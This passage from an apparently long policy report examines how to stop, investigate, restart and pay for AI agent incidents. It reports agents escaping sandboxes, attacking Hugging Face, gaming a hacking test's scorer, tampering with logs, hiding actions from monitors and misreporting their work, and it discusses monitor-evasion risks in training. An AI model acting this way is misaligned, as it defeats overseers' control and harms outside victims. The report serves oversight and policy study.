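probability that the agent really has escaped × 0.5 × $10 billion > $200 million,

which means a probability above 4 per cent. Now suppose officials could achieve the same effect by cutting off only the agents with internet access, at a cost of $20 million. They could justify that order at a probability of 0.4 per cent. With a narrow option available, an official can act on a vague early report, whereas someone with only a single large switch has to wait for better evidence.

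The numbers are invented, and real officials would not know the probability to within a factor of ten. Still, the comparison between the two orders holds even if the damage estimate is wrong, as long as both orders work equally well. If the narrow order might miss some of the agents, the wider one can be worth its extra cost.

Developers can build narrow emergency controls into their products. Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, distinguishes circuit breakers from kill switches. A circuit breaker trips when a model produces a certain kind of output, such as the solution to a problem that had prevented someone from carrying out a biological attack. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the whole system. The circuit breaker disrupts ordinary users much less, but it catches only the outputs its designers anticipated.

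Stopping an agent can also cause damage. An agent halted while moving patient records may leave half of them in the old system and half in the new one. Factory machines are designed to stop in a safe position, and an agent needs a similar safeguard, such as finishing or undoing its current step before it stops. In an emergency the commander may decide to accept a damaged database, but the hospital should at least get a few minutes' notice to switch to paper.

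### Models that nobody can switch off

Everything so far assumes that somebody controls the computers on which a model runs. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded them, nobody can shut down every copy from one place. A government could order a website to remove the file, but this would only prevent new downloads.

Somani and colleagues note that people can modify and use such models with little oversight, so early signs of trouble are harder to detect. According to *Al Bayan*, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. Stolen copies of a model's weights are also difficult to disable.

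It is easier to stop people from running a large model than a small one, because a large model needs more hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so running it takes at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent that many chips, and a cloud company that knew what to look for could cut them off. But the company may not be able to tell which model a customer is running without inspecting private data, and a government would have to reach cloud companies in many countries. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so people can use it without a cloud company.

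Responders cannot shut down small public models, so they have to limit the harm in other ways. They can block the accounts and servers an attacker uses, warn likely victims, fix the software flaw being exploited and help the police find the attacker. Cyber teams already do this with malicious software, which cannot be switched off either. This is slower than shutting down a model, and it works better if hospitals and water companies have strengthened their defences beforehand.

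This is a fair argument for caution before publishing the weights of a very capable model, since publication cannot be reversed in an emergency, but it does not show that every public model is dangerous. Public weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers, so a shutdown order to a distant company would not interrupt the hospital's work.

### Agreeing on help before anyone needs it

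Most serious AI incidents will involve more than one country. The developer may be American, the data centre Irish and the victims Brazilian. Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements for such cases now and keep them ready, because officials will not have time to negotiate them during a crisis.

Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigeration gases that warm the climate. A draft led by the United States had existed for years before enough governments were willing to sign. Chatham House draws three lessons from this and similar cases. The draft should settle the scope and main obligations, the agreement should have separate parts so that governments can use those that fit the crisis, and existing institutions should be able to enforce it.

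The Kigali Amendment is a better example of passing new rules after a crisis than of responding during one. It dealt with a problem that unfolded over decades, and a draft treaty on AI would not help an official who needs a foreign data centre to cut off a customer immediately. Chatham House writes mostly about how good long-term rules can emerge from a crisis, and the example works well for that purpose.

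Mutual aid between American states is closer to what a responder needs. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996, a governor can ask other states for crews and equipment. The states have agreed in advance that the one asking for help pays for it, recognises the visiting crews' professional licences, and treats those crews as its own staff if someone sues. Fire engines can therefore cross a state line while the fire is still burning, and the states can settle the bill later.

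Chatham House proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with rapid-response teams of technical experts drawn from allied countries. It thinks the international network of AI safety institutes would be the best host, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with the main developers. It suggests starting with governments that trust each other with intelligence, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). That is realistic, but it leaves out China, which has several of the leading developers. In a crisis involving China, governments would have to rely on the new American channel to Beijing, and diplomats would be relaying technical questions that engineers could answer faster.

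At home, Chatham House wants governments to have emergency powers that start automatically when set conditions occur. Governments could then demand data from companies quickly and temporarily limit how they operate, subject to judicial oversight and strict transparency. Automatic activation would keep everyone from waiting for someone else to declare an emergency. It would also let a faulty sensor or an attacker trigger a shutdown, so it is safer for steps that cause little disruption. For example, a set condition could oblige a developer to preserve its logs and join a call, and a named official could then decide whether to switch anything off.

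Governments could agree on several practical points without a treaty. A cloud company needs to know whose requests from abroad it can trust, and how to check at night that the caller is genuine. It also needs to know that its own government will protect it if it cuts off a customer who turns out to be innocent. Without that assurance, its lawyers will want to wait for a court order.

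## Finding the cause and deciding when to restart

Once responders have stopped a dangerous system, its owner will usually want to restart it. A closed chemical plant earns nothing, and an AI company that pauses training may fall behind its competitors. Recovery therefore begins with a dispute about what the owner must find out and repair, and whom it must convince, before work resumes.

### The reactor that stayed shut until 1985

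Three Mile Island had two reactors. The core of Unit 2 partly melted in March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged and was shut for refuelling at the time. It had a similar design and the same operator, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to stay shut until public hearings had examined whether the company could run it safely.

The hearings covered equipment, staffing, training and emergency plans, and new problems kept coming up. In 1981 the NRC learned that operators had cheated on their licensing exams. The same year the company found that thousands of steam generator tubes had corroded while the reactor stood idle. In 1984 the plant's former operating company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests falsified at Unit 2 before the accident. The commissioners voted 4–1 in May 1985 to allow a restart, and Unit 1 started up that October after the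 Supreme Court declined to block it.

The reactor was shut for six and a half years, probably longer than safety required. Legal argument took up much of that time, and the corrosion shows that a long shutdown can itself cause damage. But the company had to convince people who lost nothing if the reactor stayed shut, and who examined its management as well as its equipment.

Seveso III, the EU's chemical accident law, also requires an operator to tell the authority after a major accident what happened, which substances were involved and how it will prevent a repeat. The authority collects the information it needs to analyse the technical, organisational and managerial causes, and makes sure the operator takes corrective action. Governments then enter the results in eMARS, a shared EU database, along with near misses that offer useful technical lessons, so that plants in other countries can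 learn from them.

Better sharing of this kind might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel didn't melt. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

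### Why investigators separate causes from blame

Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there cut back the cooling water too. The commission that President Carter appointed asked why trained people had done this, whereas an inquiry meant to assign blame could have stopped once it knew whether they had broken a rule. The commission found that their training was poor and their control room confusing. For instance, a panel light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. If the NRC had only punished the operators, the next crew would have had the same light and the same training.

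Witnesses also behave differently in the two kinds of inquiry, because an engineer who expects to be sued will say as little as possible. American law therefore keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, out of lawsuits for damages. The board cannot fine anyone or ground an airline, so people have less reason to fear it. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a similar five-member body, with no regulatory powers, for major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov.

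A society needs inquiries into responsibility as well as inquiries into causes, because victims have claims and some people are reckless. China's general emergency plan assigns both tasks to a single inquiry. That is simpler, but the engineers who know most about a failure may then have the most to lose by describing it.

American AI companies face the same problem. Their lawyers will want to protect internal investigations with legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain legal communications from a court. The National Law Review notes that the federal practices of October 2026 do not deal with privilege, and suggests that companies conduct incident investigations and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but a report written to protect a company in court may never reach other developers who could learn from it.

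After an AI agent escapes, investigators have to explain both how it got out and why it tried. How it got out is usually easier to establish, because a fault such as a misconfigured firewall leaves evidence. Its reasons for trying are hard to find because the agent may act differently when staff run it again. If it misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs, they need about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

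OpenAI's guidelines for its own training call for two kinds of experiment to get round this, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In resampling, researchers run the model many times from the same situation and count how often it misbehaves. In ablation, they remove one ingredient, such as a set of training tasks, and see whether the count falls. If the agent breaks out in 20 of 1,000 runs with those tasks and in only 2 of 1,000 without them, the tasks are a likely cause, though the researchers still have to find out what in them had that effect.

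### Six steps before an agent runs again

The National Law Review describes what operators should do under the seventh of the voluntary federal practices, which covers restarting agents after a control incident.

Operators begin by rebuilding the system from verified baselines, meaning saved copies they know to be sound, of the model's weights, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the settings for each tool. A technician can check that a file of weights matches the approved original, as with ordinary software, but a match shows only that nobody has altered the file. The model may already have had the tendency to break out before anyone saved it.

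Choosing how far back to restore a system is also difficult. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11, 2026, but they had been using an unsanctioned message board since about July 7. A copy of their test environment from July 10 would predate the attack but could still contain whatever they had set up to communicate.

Next, the operator repairs any weakness the agents exploited, or reports it if the faulty software belongs to someone else. Before the restart, staff check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

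The fourth step is to verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. This is a good test because a company can fail it, but passing proves less than it may seem to because the test covers few cases. A few years without a catastrophe prove little about AI developers for the same reason. A monitor that flags all 30 variations of the incident written by staff could still miss almost 10 per cent of such cases. If 1,200 agents each made one attempt, it could miss nearly 120. A replay also tests only for the kind of incident that has already happened.

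The operator also records its decision to restart and the risk it is accepting, and writes an after-action report. Putting the remaining risk in writing makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody knew about it. But the same managers write the document and accept the risk. Under another of the federal practices, work should start or resume only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied.

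The last step, "training-safe recovery", has no close parallel in older industries. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. If an agent gets the reward by cheating, training on that episode makes cheating more likely. An obvious fix, penalising every episode in which the monitor catches cheating, can make things worse because the agent can earn the same reward by cheating in ways the monitor does not detect.

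An invented example shows how such a repair could look like a success:

| In 10,000 runs | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cheats | 100 | 20 |
| The monitor catches it | 90 | 2 |
| Nobody notices | 10 | 18 |

The number of undetected cases of cheating has almost doubled and the monitor has become nearly useless, but the managers are pleased because alarms have fallen by 98 per cent and cheating by 80 per cent.

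Under the federal practice, procedures should therefore neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers have already made one mistake of this kind, when graders accidentally scored a model's chain of thought. This is the text a model writes while working through a problem, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. A model that gets better marks for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the case but argues that companies increasingly need outsiders to judge whether they have enough evidence for their claims about risk.

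### Learning for next time in China

China's TC260 guide leaves much more of this to the provider. Zhang and colleagues write that in the guide's last stage, providers assess their own responses after the emergency has passed. The service is normally running again by then, because the guide treats restoring it as part of handling the emergency. By contrast, the reactor at Three Mile Island stayed off during the inquiry.

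The Chinese order, in which service is restored before the review is finished, is reasonable for a leaked database or an overloaded chatbot, because customers need the service and a technician can confirm that the leak has stopped. It is risky for an agent that broke its limits for unknown reasons, since the agent could break them again while the provider is still writing its review. The Cyberspace Administration could presumably keep the service suspended until then.

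Zhang and colleagues' proposals, such as no-blame inquiries, improve on self-assessment, but they too are mostly about learning. A developer could carry out all of them without determining whether the model in question was ready to restart.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data behind earlier drafts. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

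Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report a day later, says the agents needed only four hours to find a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats.

The repair depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by restricting access to the answers. But agents that work for days to fool a scoring program may do the same in any test scored by a program, including tests unrelated to hacking. OpenAI would then have to change how it trains and grades its models, which takes much longer than closing a gap in a firewall.

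The agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. Someone investigating an agent therefore has to check first that it could not reach the records, or compare them with records from another company's systems. Air crash investigators don't need this step because they can assume that the aircraft did not alter the data in its flight recorder.

Six days is very little time for an incident involving about 1,200 agents. In late July OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the model that was largely responsible, which was sensible containment but makes it harder for outsiders to rerun the model and look for causes. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR has since asked for much broader access, including running the models involved and analysing their training data. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents. It has documented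 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring system in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

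The terms of this review were stricter than those of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. The company says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. That is the most serious gap for anyone judging a restart. The evaluators already knew where the weaknesses were, and a second visit could have established whether the repairs worked.

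### The restarts of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI later disclosed in *Path to Astra* that it started the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold and two days after the outside report on Hugging Face came out. The company had no obligation to wait for that report or to satisfy its three authors.

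Anthropic also paused some of its work. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A partial pause disrupts less work than stopping everything and lets a company resume one kind of work at a time, but it relies on the company's own judgement of which environments are risky.

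OpenAI's second big pause began on 20 September, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before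 anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

This was a demanding test, and it made other companies safer too. The table compares the two newspapers' reports with the six American steps, which the agencies published two weeks after the restart.

| Step | OpenAI's restart of 1 October |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from verified baselines | No mention |
| Repair or report weaknesses | OpenAI fixed its settings and told outside software developers about the flaws |
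| Check monitors and shutdown | OpenAI improved both |
| Test the new controls against the incident | Agents attacked the new defences, with no mention of a replay |
| Record the remaining risk | No mention |
| Avoid training that hides misbehaviour | No mention |

OpenAI may have done more than the newspapers report. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a harder route, and agents in July had shown that they would put in days of effort.

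The repairs mostly deal with how an agent gets out. OpenAI also cut off internet access, a strong measure that should work even if nobody understands the agents' behaviour. But these changes don't explain why an agent in a training run went looking for an outside chatbot, and eleven days is a short time to find out.

| Restart | Who decided | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, October 1985 | The NRC | A majority of its commissioners, or a court |
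| OpenAI's largest training run, 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders and board |
| Anthropic's higher-risk environments, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's leaders and board |
| OpenAI's most advanced models, 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders and board, or a court |

The last row includes a court because Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails that a third party had approved, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Uthmeier announced this on 28 September, three days before training resumed. A judge can stop a company but has no staff to examine a training run, so a court is a poor substitute for a regulator like the NRC.

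Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Leadership could therefore approve a restart against the group's advice.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed an approach closer to that of reactor owners. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

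A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no agent in this run can reach the internet unnoticed". Its writers break this into smaller claims that they can support with evidence, for example that all traffic passes through one gateway, that the monitor reads everything at the gateway and that agents cannot alter the monitor. A critic can then challenge each claim separately. If the agents have a second route to the internet, the claim about the single gateway is false and the main claim fails too.

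Safety cases suit a reactor better than an AI training run, because the reactor stays the same after engineers describe it. Training changes the model, so evidence from the first week may no longer apply by the fourth. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an aspiration.

卜 describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes the case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
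2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
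5. If a new discovery undermines the case, such as an unknown software flaw, the company activates a plan for pausing all the runs it affects.

Auditors would get enough access to check the case, and a board committee could read it. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the root cause and publish its conclusions.

The vetoes would be a real change from the April 2025 framework, because the head of safety could stop a run that everyone else wanted. But everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI. The proposal also makes the leader of each run answerable for incidents and counts safety in performance reviews. That should encourage care beforehand, but it may also discourage staff from reporting a small incident that would count against their boss.

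Mowshowitz calls the full version a good list to aim for, though he doubts it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He wants an agent's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the agent gives up. He is right, since blocked attempts are the best early evidence that the cause is still there. He also quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes training must go on and tries to minimize incidents. Heelan thinks that before a company trains at all, it should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems.

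OpenAI resumed training three days later, while it was still introducing the guidelines. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentions a safety case or a dissent report for that restart, or names the people who approved it.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. According to thezvi, OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it. If the dishonesty arose during the earlier reinforcement learning, going back to the base model is a sound way to remove it. But if the new training penalises only the lies that testers detect, the next model may score better because it lies in ways testers miss.

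By November OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model is powerful enough to need this proof. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Companies could compare their models this way if they used the same text, but perplexity measures a model's ability and doesn't show whether it behaves well.

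Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. In spring 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had the other American reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for modifications, so the plant's owner was not the only one to lose money. An AI regulator could spread the burden in the same way after a serious incident by requiring every developer with similar agents to run the same checks before continuing.

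### A checklist for judging a restart

- Can the company explain why the agent acted, as well as how it got out? If not, do the new controls work without that explanation?
- Have outsiders checked the repairs, or only found the faults?
- Did the company test the new controls on the original incident, on variations of it and on attacks it had not planned for?
- Has anyone trained the model on what the monitors caught?
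- Who accepted the remaining risk in writing, and what event would stop the work again?
- Could someone who gains nothing from the restart have refused it, and did that person see the evidence beforehand?

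## Repairing the harm: who owes what to those affected

A developer can repair its model and resume training while a hospital that its agent broke into is still keeping records on paper. Recovery also requires deciding who owes what to that hospital and its patients. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that research on responsible AI has made much more progress on preventing harm than on compensation and liability. AI laws also address prevention more fully than compensation and liability.

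Older fields recognise five duties after a disaster. The table compares them with the position for AI in early December 2026.

| Duty | What older law provides | What AI rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the people affected | Data-breach laws | A voluntary American practice |
| Help them restore their systems | Oil companies must pay to clean up their spills | Voluntary sharing of records, with no duty to pay |
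| Pay for their losses | Negligence and product liability | EU liability for defective software from 9 December, with stricter American rules only proposed |
| Fund losses that no company can pay | Nuclear insurance pools | Proposals only |
| Rebuild public services | Disaster aid | Nothing specific to AI |

### Telling the people affected

Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that loses personal data must tell the people concerned without undue delay if the loss puts them at high risk. American health privacy rules allow at most 60 days from discovery. National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response* notes that many contracts between businesses require notice within 24 to 72 hours. These rules apply to an organisation that held someone's data or supplied a service, and their drafters did not expect the intruder to contact the victim.

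Under the voluntary federal practices of October 2026, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to another target, according to the National Law Review. The developer should also give the victims' security staff a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. Staff at a hospital, for example, could then search for the agent's exact commands instead of checking every machine.

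A developer that ignores this advice breaks no AI law. The Californian, New York and EU rules require developers to report incidents to authorities, and NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body. An authority could pass the warning on, but that adds a step.

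The security executive who criticised the federal practices in TechRadar for neglecting victims lists three long delays.

| Who was affected | What the agents did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police | Sent a fabricated tip on 18 July | 72 days before anyone detected it |
| Services Australia | Broke into the Medicare statistics portal | 84 days, by the government's count, before OpenAI told the agency |
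| Three companies | Broke into their systems in May | About four months before Google confirmed that its Gemini model was responsible |

Companies typically keep their security logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had about six days left to copy the record of the break-in, and the companies that Gemini breached might already have deleted theirs. So late notice also makes it harder to repair the damage and claim compensation for it.

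### Getting their systems working again

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress made the owners of leaking ships and wells pay for the clean-up whether or not they had been careless. If the owner is slow, or nobody knows whose oil it is, the Coast Guard can start the clean-up with money from a trust fund funded by a tax on oil. It then tries to recover the cost from the owner.

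No AI rule makes a developer pay to clean up after its agent. Under the federal practices, the developer should revoke any credentials the agent obtained, but only those under the developer's control. As TechRadar points out, the victim still has to deal with passwords and access tokens inside its own systems. The victim also has to search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account, an altered program or notes for other agents.

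SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, uses a checklist to ask companies in this position whether their plans cover a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. It also asks what they would do if their AI provider refused to handle files from the attack. This could easily happen, since a model trained to refuse hacking requests may not be able to tell an investigator from an attacker.

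In 2021 the US Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund and gave it $20 million a year for five years. The Secretary of Homeland Security can open the fund by declaring a significant incident. The incident must be likely to harm interests such as national security, the economy or public health, and the Secretary must find that other resources are probably insufficient. CISA can then help public and private victims analyse the attack, hunt for intruders and replace equipment.

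An AI agent's break-in to hospital computers should qualify for help from the fund, because the law defines an incident by the unauthorised danger to computer systems and does not require a human attacker. A chatbot helping someone grow a biological virus would not qualify. The fund is also small. The British government estimated that the WannaCry attack cost the health service in England £92 million, which at most exchange rates in recent years is more than the fund's entire $100 million. And CISA's help would not replace the income a hospital loses when it cancels operations.

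### Suing for the losses

A victim normally has to sue to recover lost income. In most countries, the usual claim is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the developer took too little care and that this caused the damage. American courts often refuse negligence damages for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged, so a public agency whose main loss was a week of staff time would have a weak claim.

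No payment to any victim of the 2026 incidents seems to have become public. The losses were mostly small, and some victims may have settled privately or chosen not to ask for payment. As far as is known, victims received only information, and it usually came late.

The EU is about to make claims easier for individuals. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files.

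It also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows if the victim has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed.

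The directive would have done little for the victims of 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face and Services Australia could not have. The models in those two incidents were also internal ones that OpenAI had not put on the market.

The AI Liability Directive, a second EU law that the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped organisations. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a developer's fault to what its system did. It would also have covered more kinds of damage, and companies could have claimed under it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

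In the United States, several writers want strict liability for the most powerful models, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, limits strict liability to developers whose most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes it for a subset of AI harms.

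One argument for strict liability is that the people at risk from AI are not the people who control it. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, found that the experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsible for reducing the risks. Strict liability would move the cost of harm to those developers.

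The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* argues that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off. Many of them already have health or property insurance. If developers must insure against the same injuries, they will raise their prices, and these customers will pay for cover twice. They then benefit only if the extra safety is worth more than the extra cost. This is a good argument about customers, but a hospital harmed by a product it never used does not pay the higher price, so strict liability looks best for harm to non-customers.

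### Proving that the AI made the difference

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove cause. Take the man who gets a chatbot to help him make a virus. Suppose that 20 in 100 people like him would succeed without the chatbot and 50 in 100 would succeed with it. Of the 50 who succeed with its help, 20 would have managed anyway. The chance that the chatbot made the difference is therefore

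(50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60 per cent.

A civil court applying a more-likely-than-not standard would find for the victims. If 30 in 100 could have succeeded alone, the probability that the chatbot made the difference drops to 40 per cent and the victims get nothing, although that is still a substantial probability. A small disagreement about an uplift study could therefore decide a case worth billions.

Victims will also struggle to obtain records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that AI companies disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that it is hard to establish who should be liable. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an attack on a model may leave no reliable forensic records, and that the supplier may have no contractual duty to help. An outsider whose systems an AI agent attacked has no contract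 with the supplier.

Vaccine law offers one way around the problem. Under an American scheme that began in 1988, someone who develops a listed injury within a set time after a vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can show another cause. A levy on each dose funds the payments. An AI law could similarly presume that an agent that broke into a system caused any damage to it in the next 30 days. This would work for break-ins, where the developer's logs show which systems the agent entered. It would not help people made ill by the virus, because the logs would not show whom it had infected.

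### When the bill is bigger than the company

A victim can win in court and still not be paid if the company responsible has no money left. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Limited assets also weaken a company's financial incentive to prevent harm. If a company with assets of $5 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million a year. But the company can lose at most its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, and a manager who looked only at the accounts would spend too little on safety.

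Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of that size without going bankrupt, but he thinks smaller firms probably could not, and he is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those judgements date from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic could now probably raise $20 billion, though a company facing such a claim might lose customers and investors just when it needed them. Newer and smaller developers are still in the position Trout described.

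Existing insurance will not fill the gap. Trout says current policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also begun adding exclusions for AI in general.

A nuclear disaster can cost far more than the operator's financial cover, as it did at Fukushima in 2011. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) liable without limit for the accident, whether or not it was at fault, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion for the plant. In December 2023 the government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion. Compensation made up ¥9.2 trillion of this, about 77 times the required security, and the rest was for decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors.

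TEPCO had unlimited liability for the Fukushima accident, but it could pay victims only because the government kept it from failing. The government created a public body that advanced the money and took majority control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and other nuclear operators are repaying the money over decades, partly through customers' electricity bills.

### How American reactors share a loss

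The US decided who would pay for a nuclear accident long before it had a large one. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now spreads the cost over two layers of insurance. The first is a $500 million policy that the owner buys for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens.

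Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so the two layers together hold

$500 million + 95 × $158 million = about $15.5 billion.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* gives a total of more than $16 billion. U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* describes a 5 per cent surcharge on the second layer, which would raise the total to about $16.3 billion and probably explains the difference.

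Now suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's own policy pays $500 million. Each of the 95 reactors then owes

($10 billion − $0.5 billion) ÷ 95 = $100 million.

A company with 20 reactors would pay $2 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The rules limit each reactor's contribution to about $25 million a year, so the company would finish paying in the fifth year.

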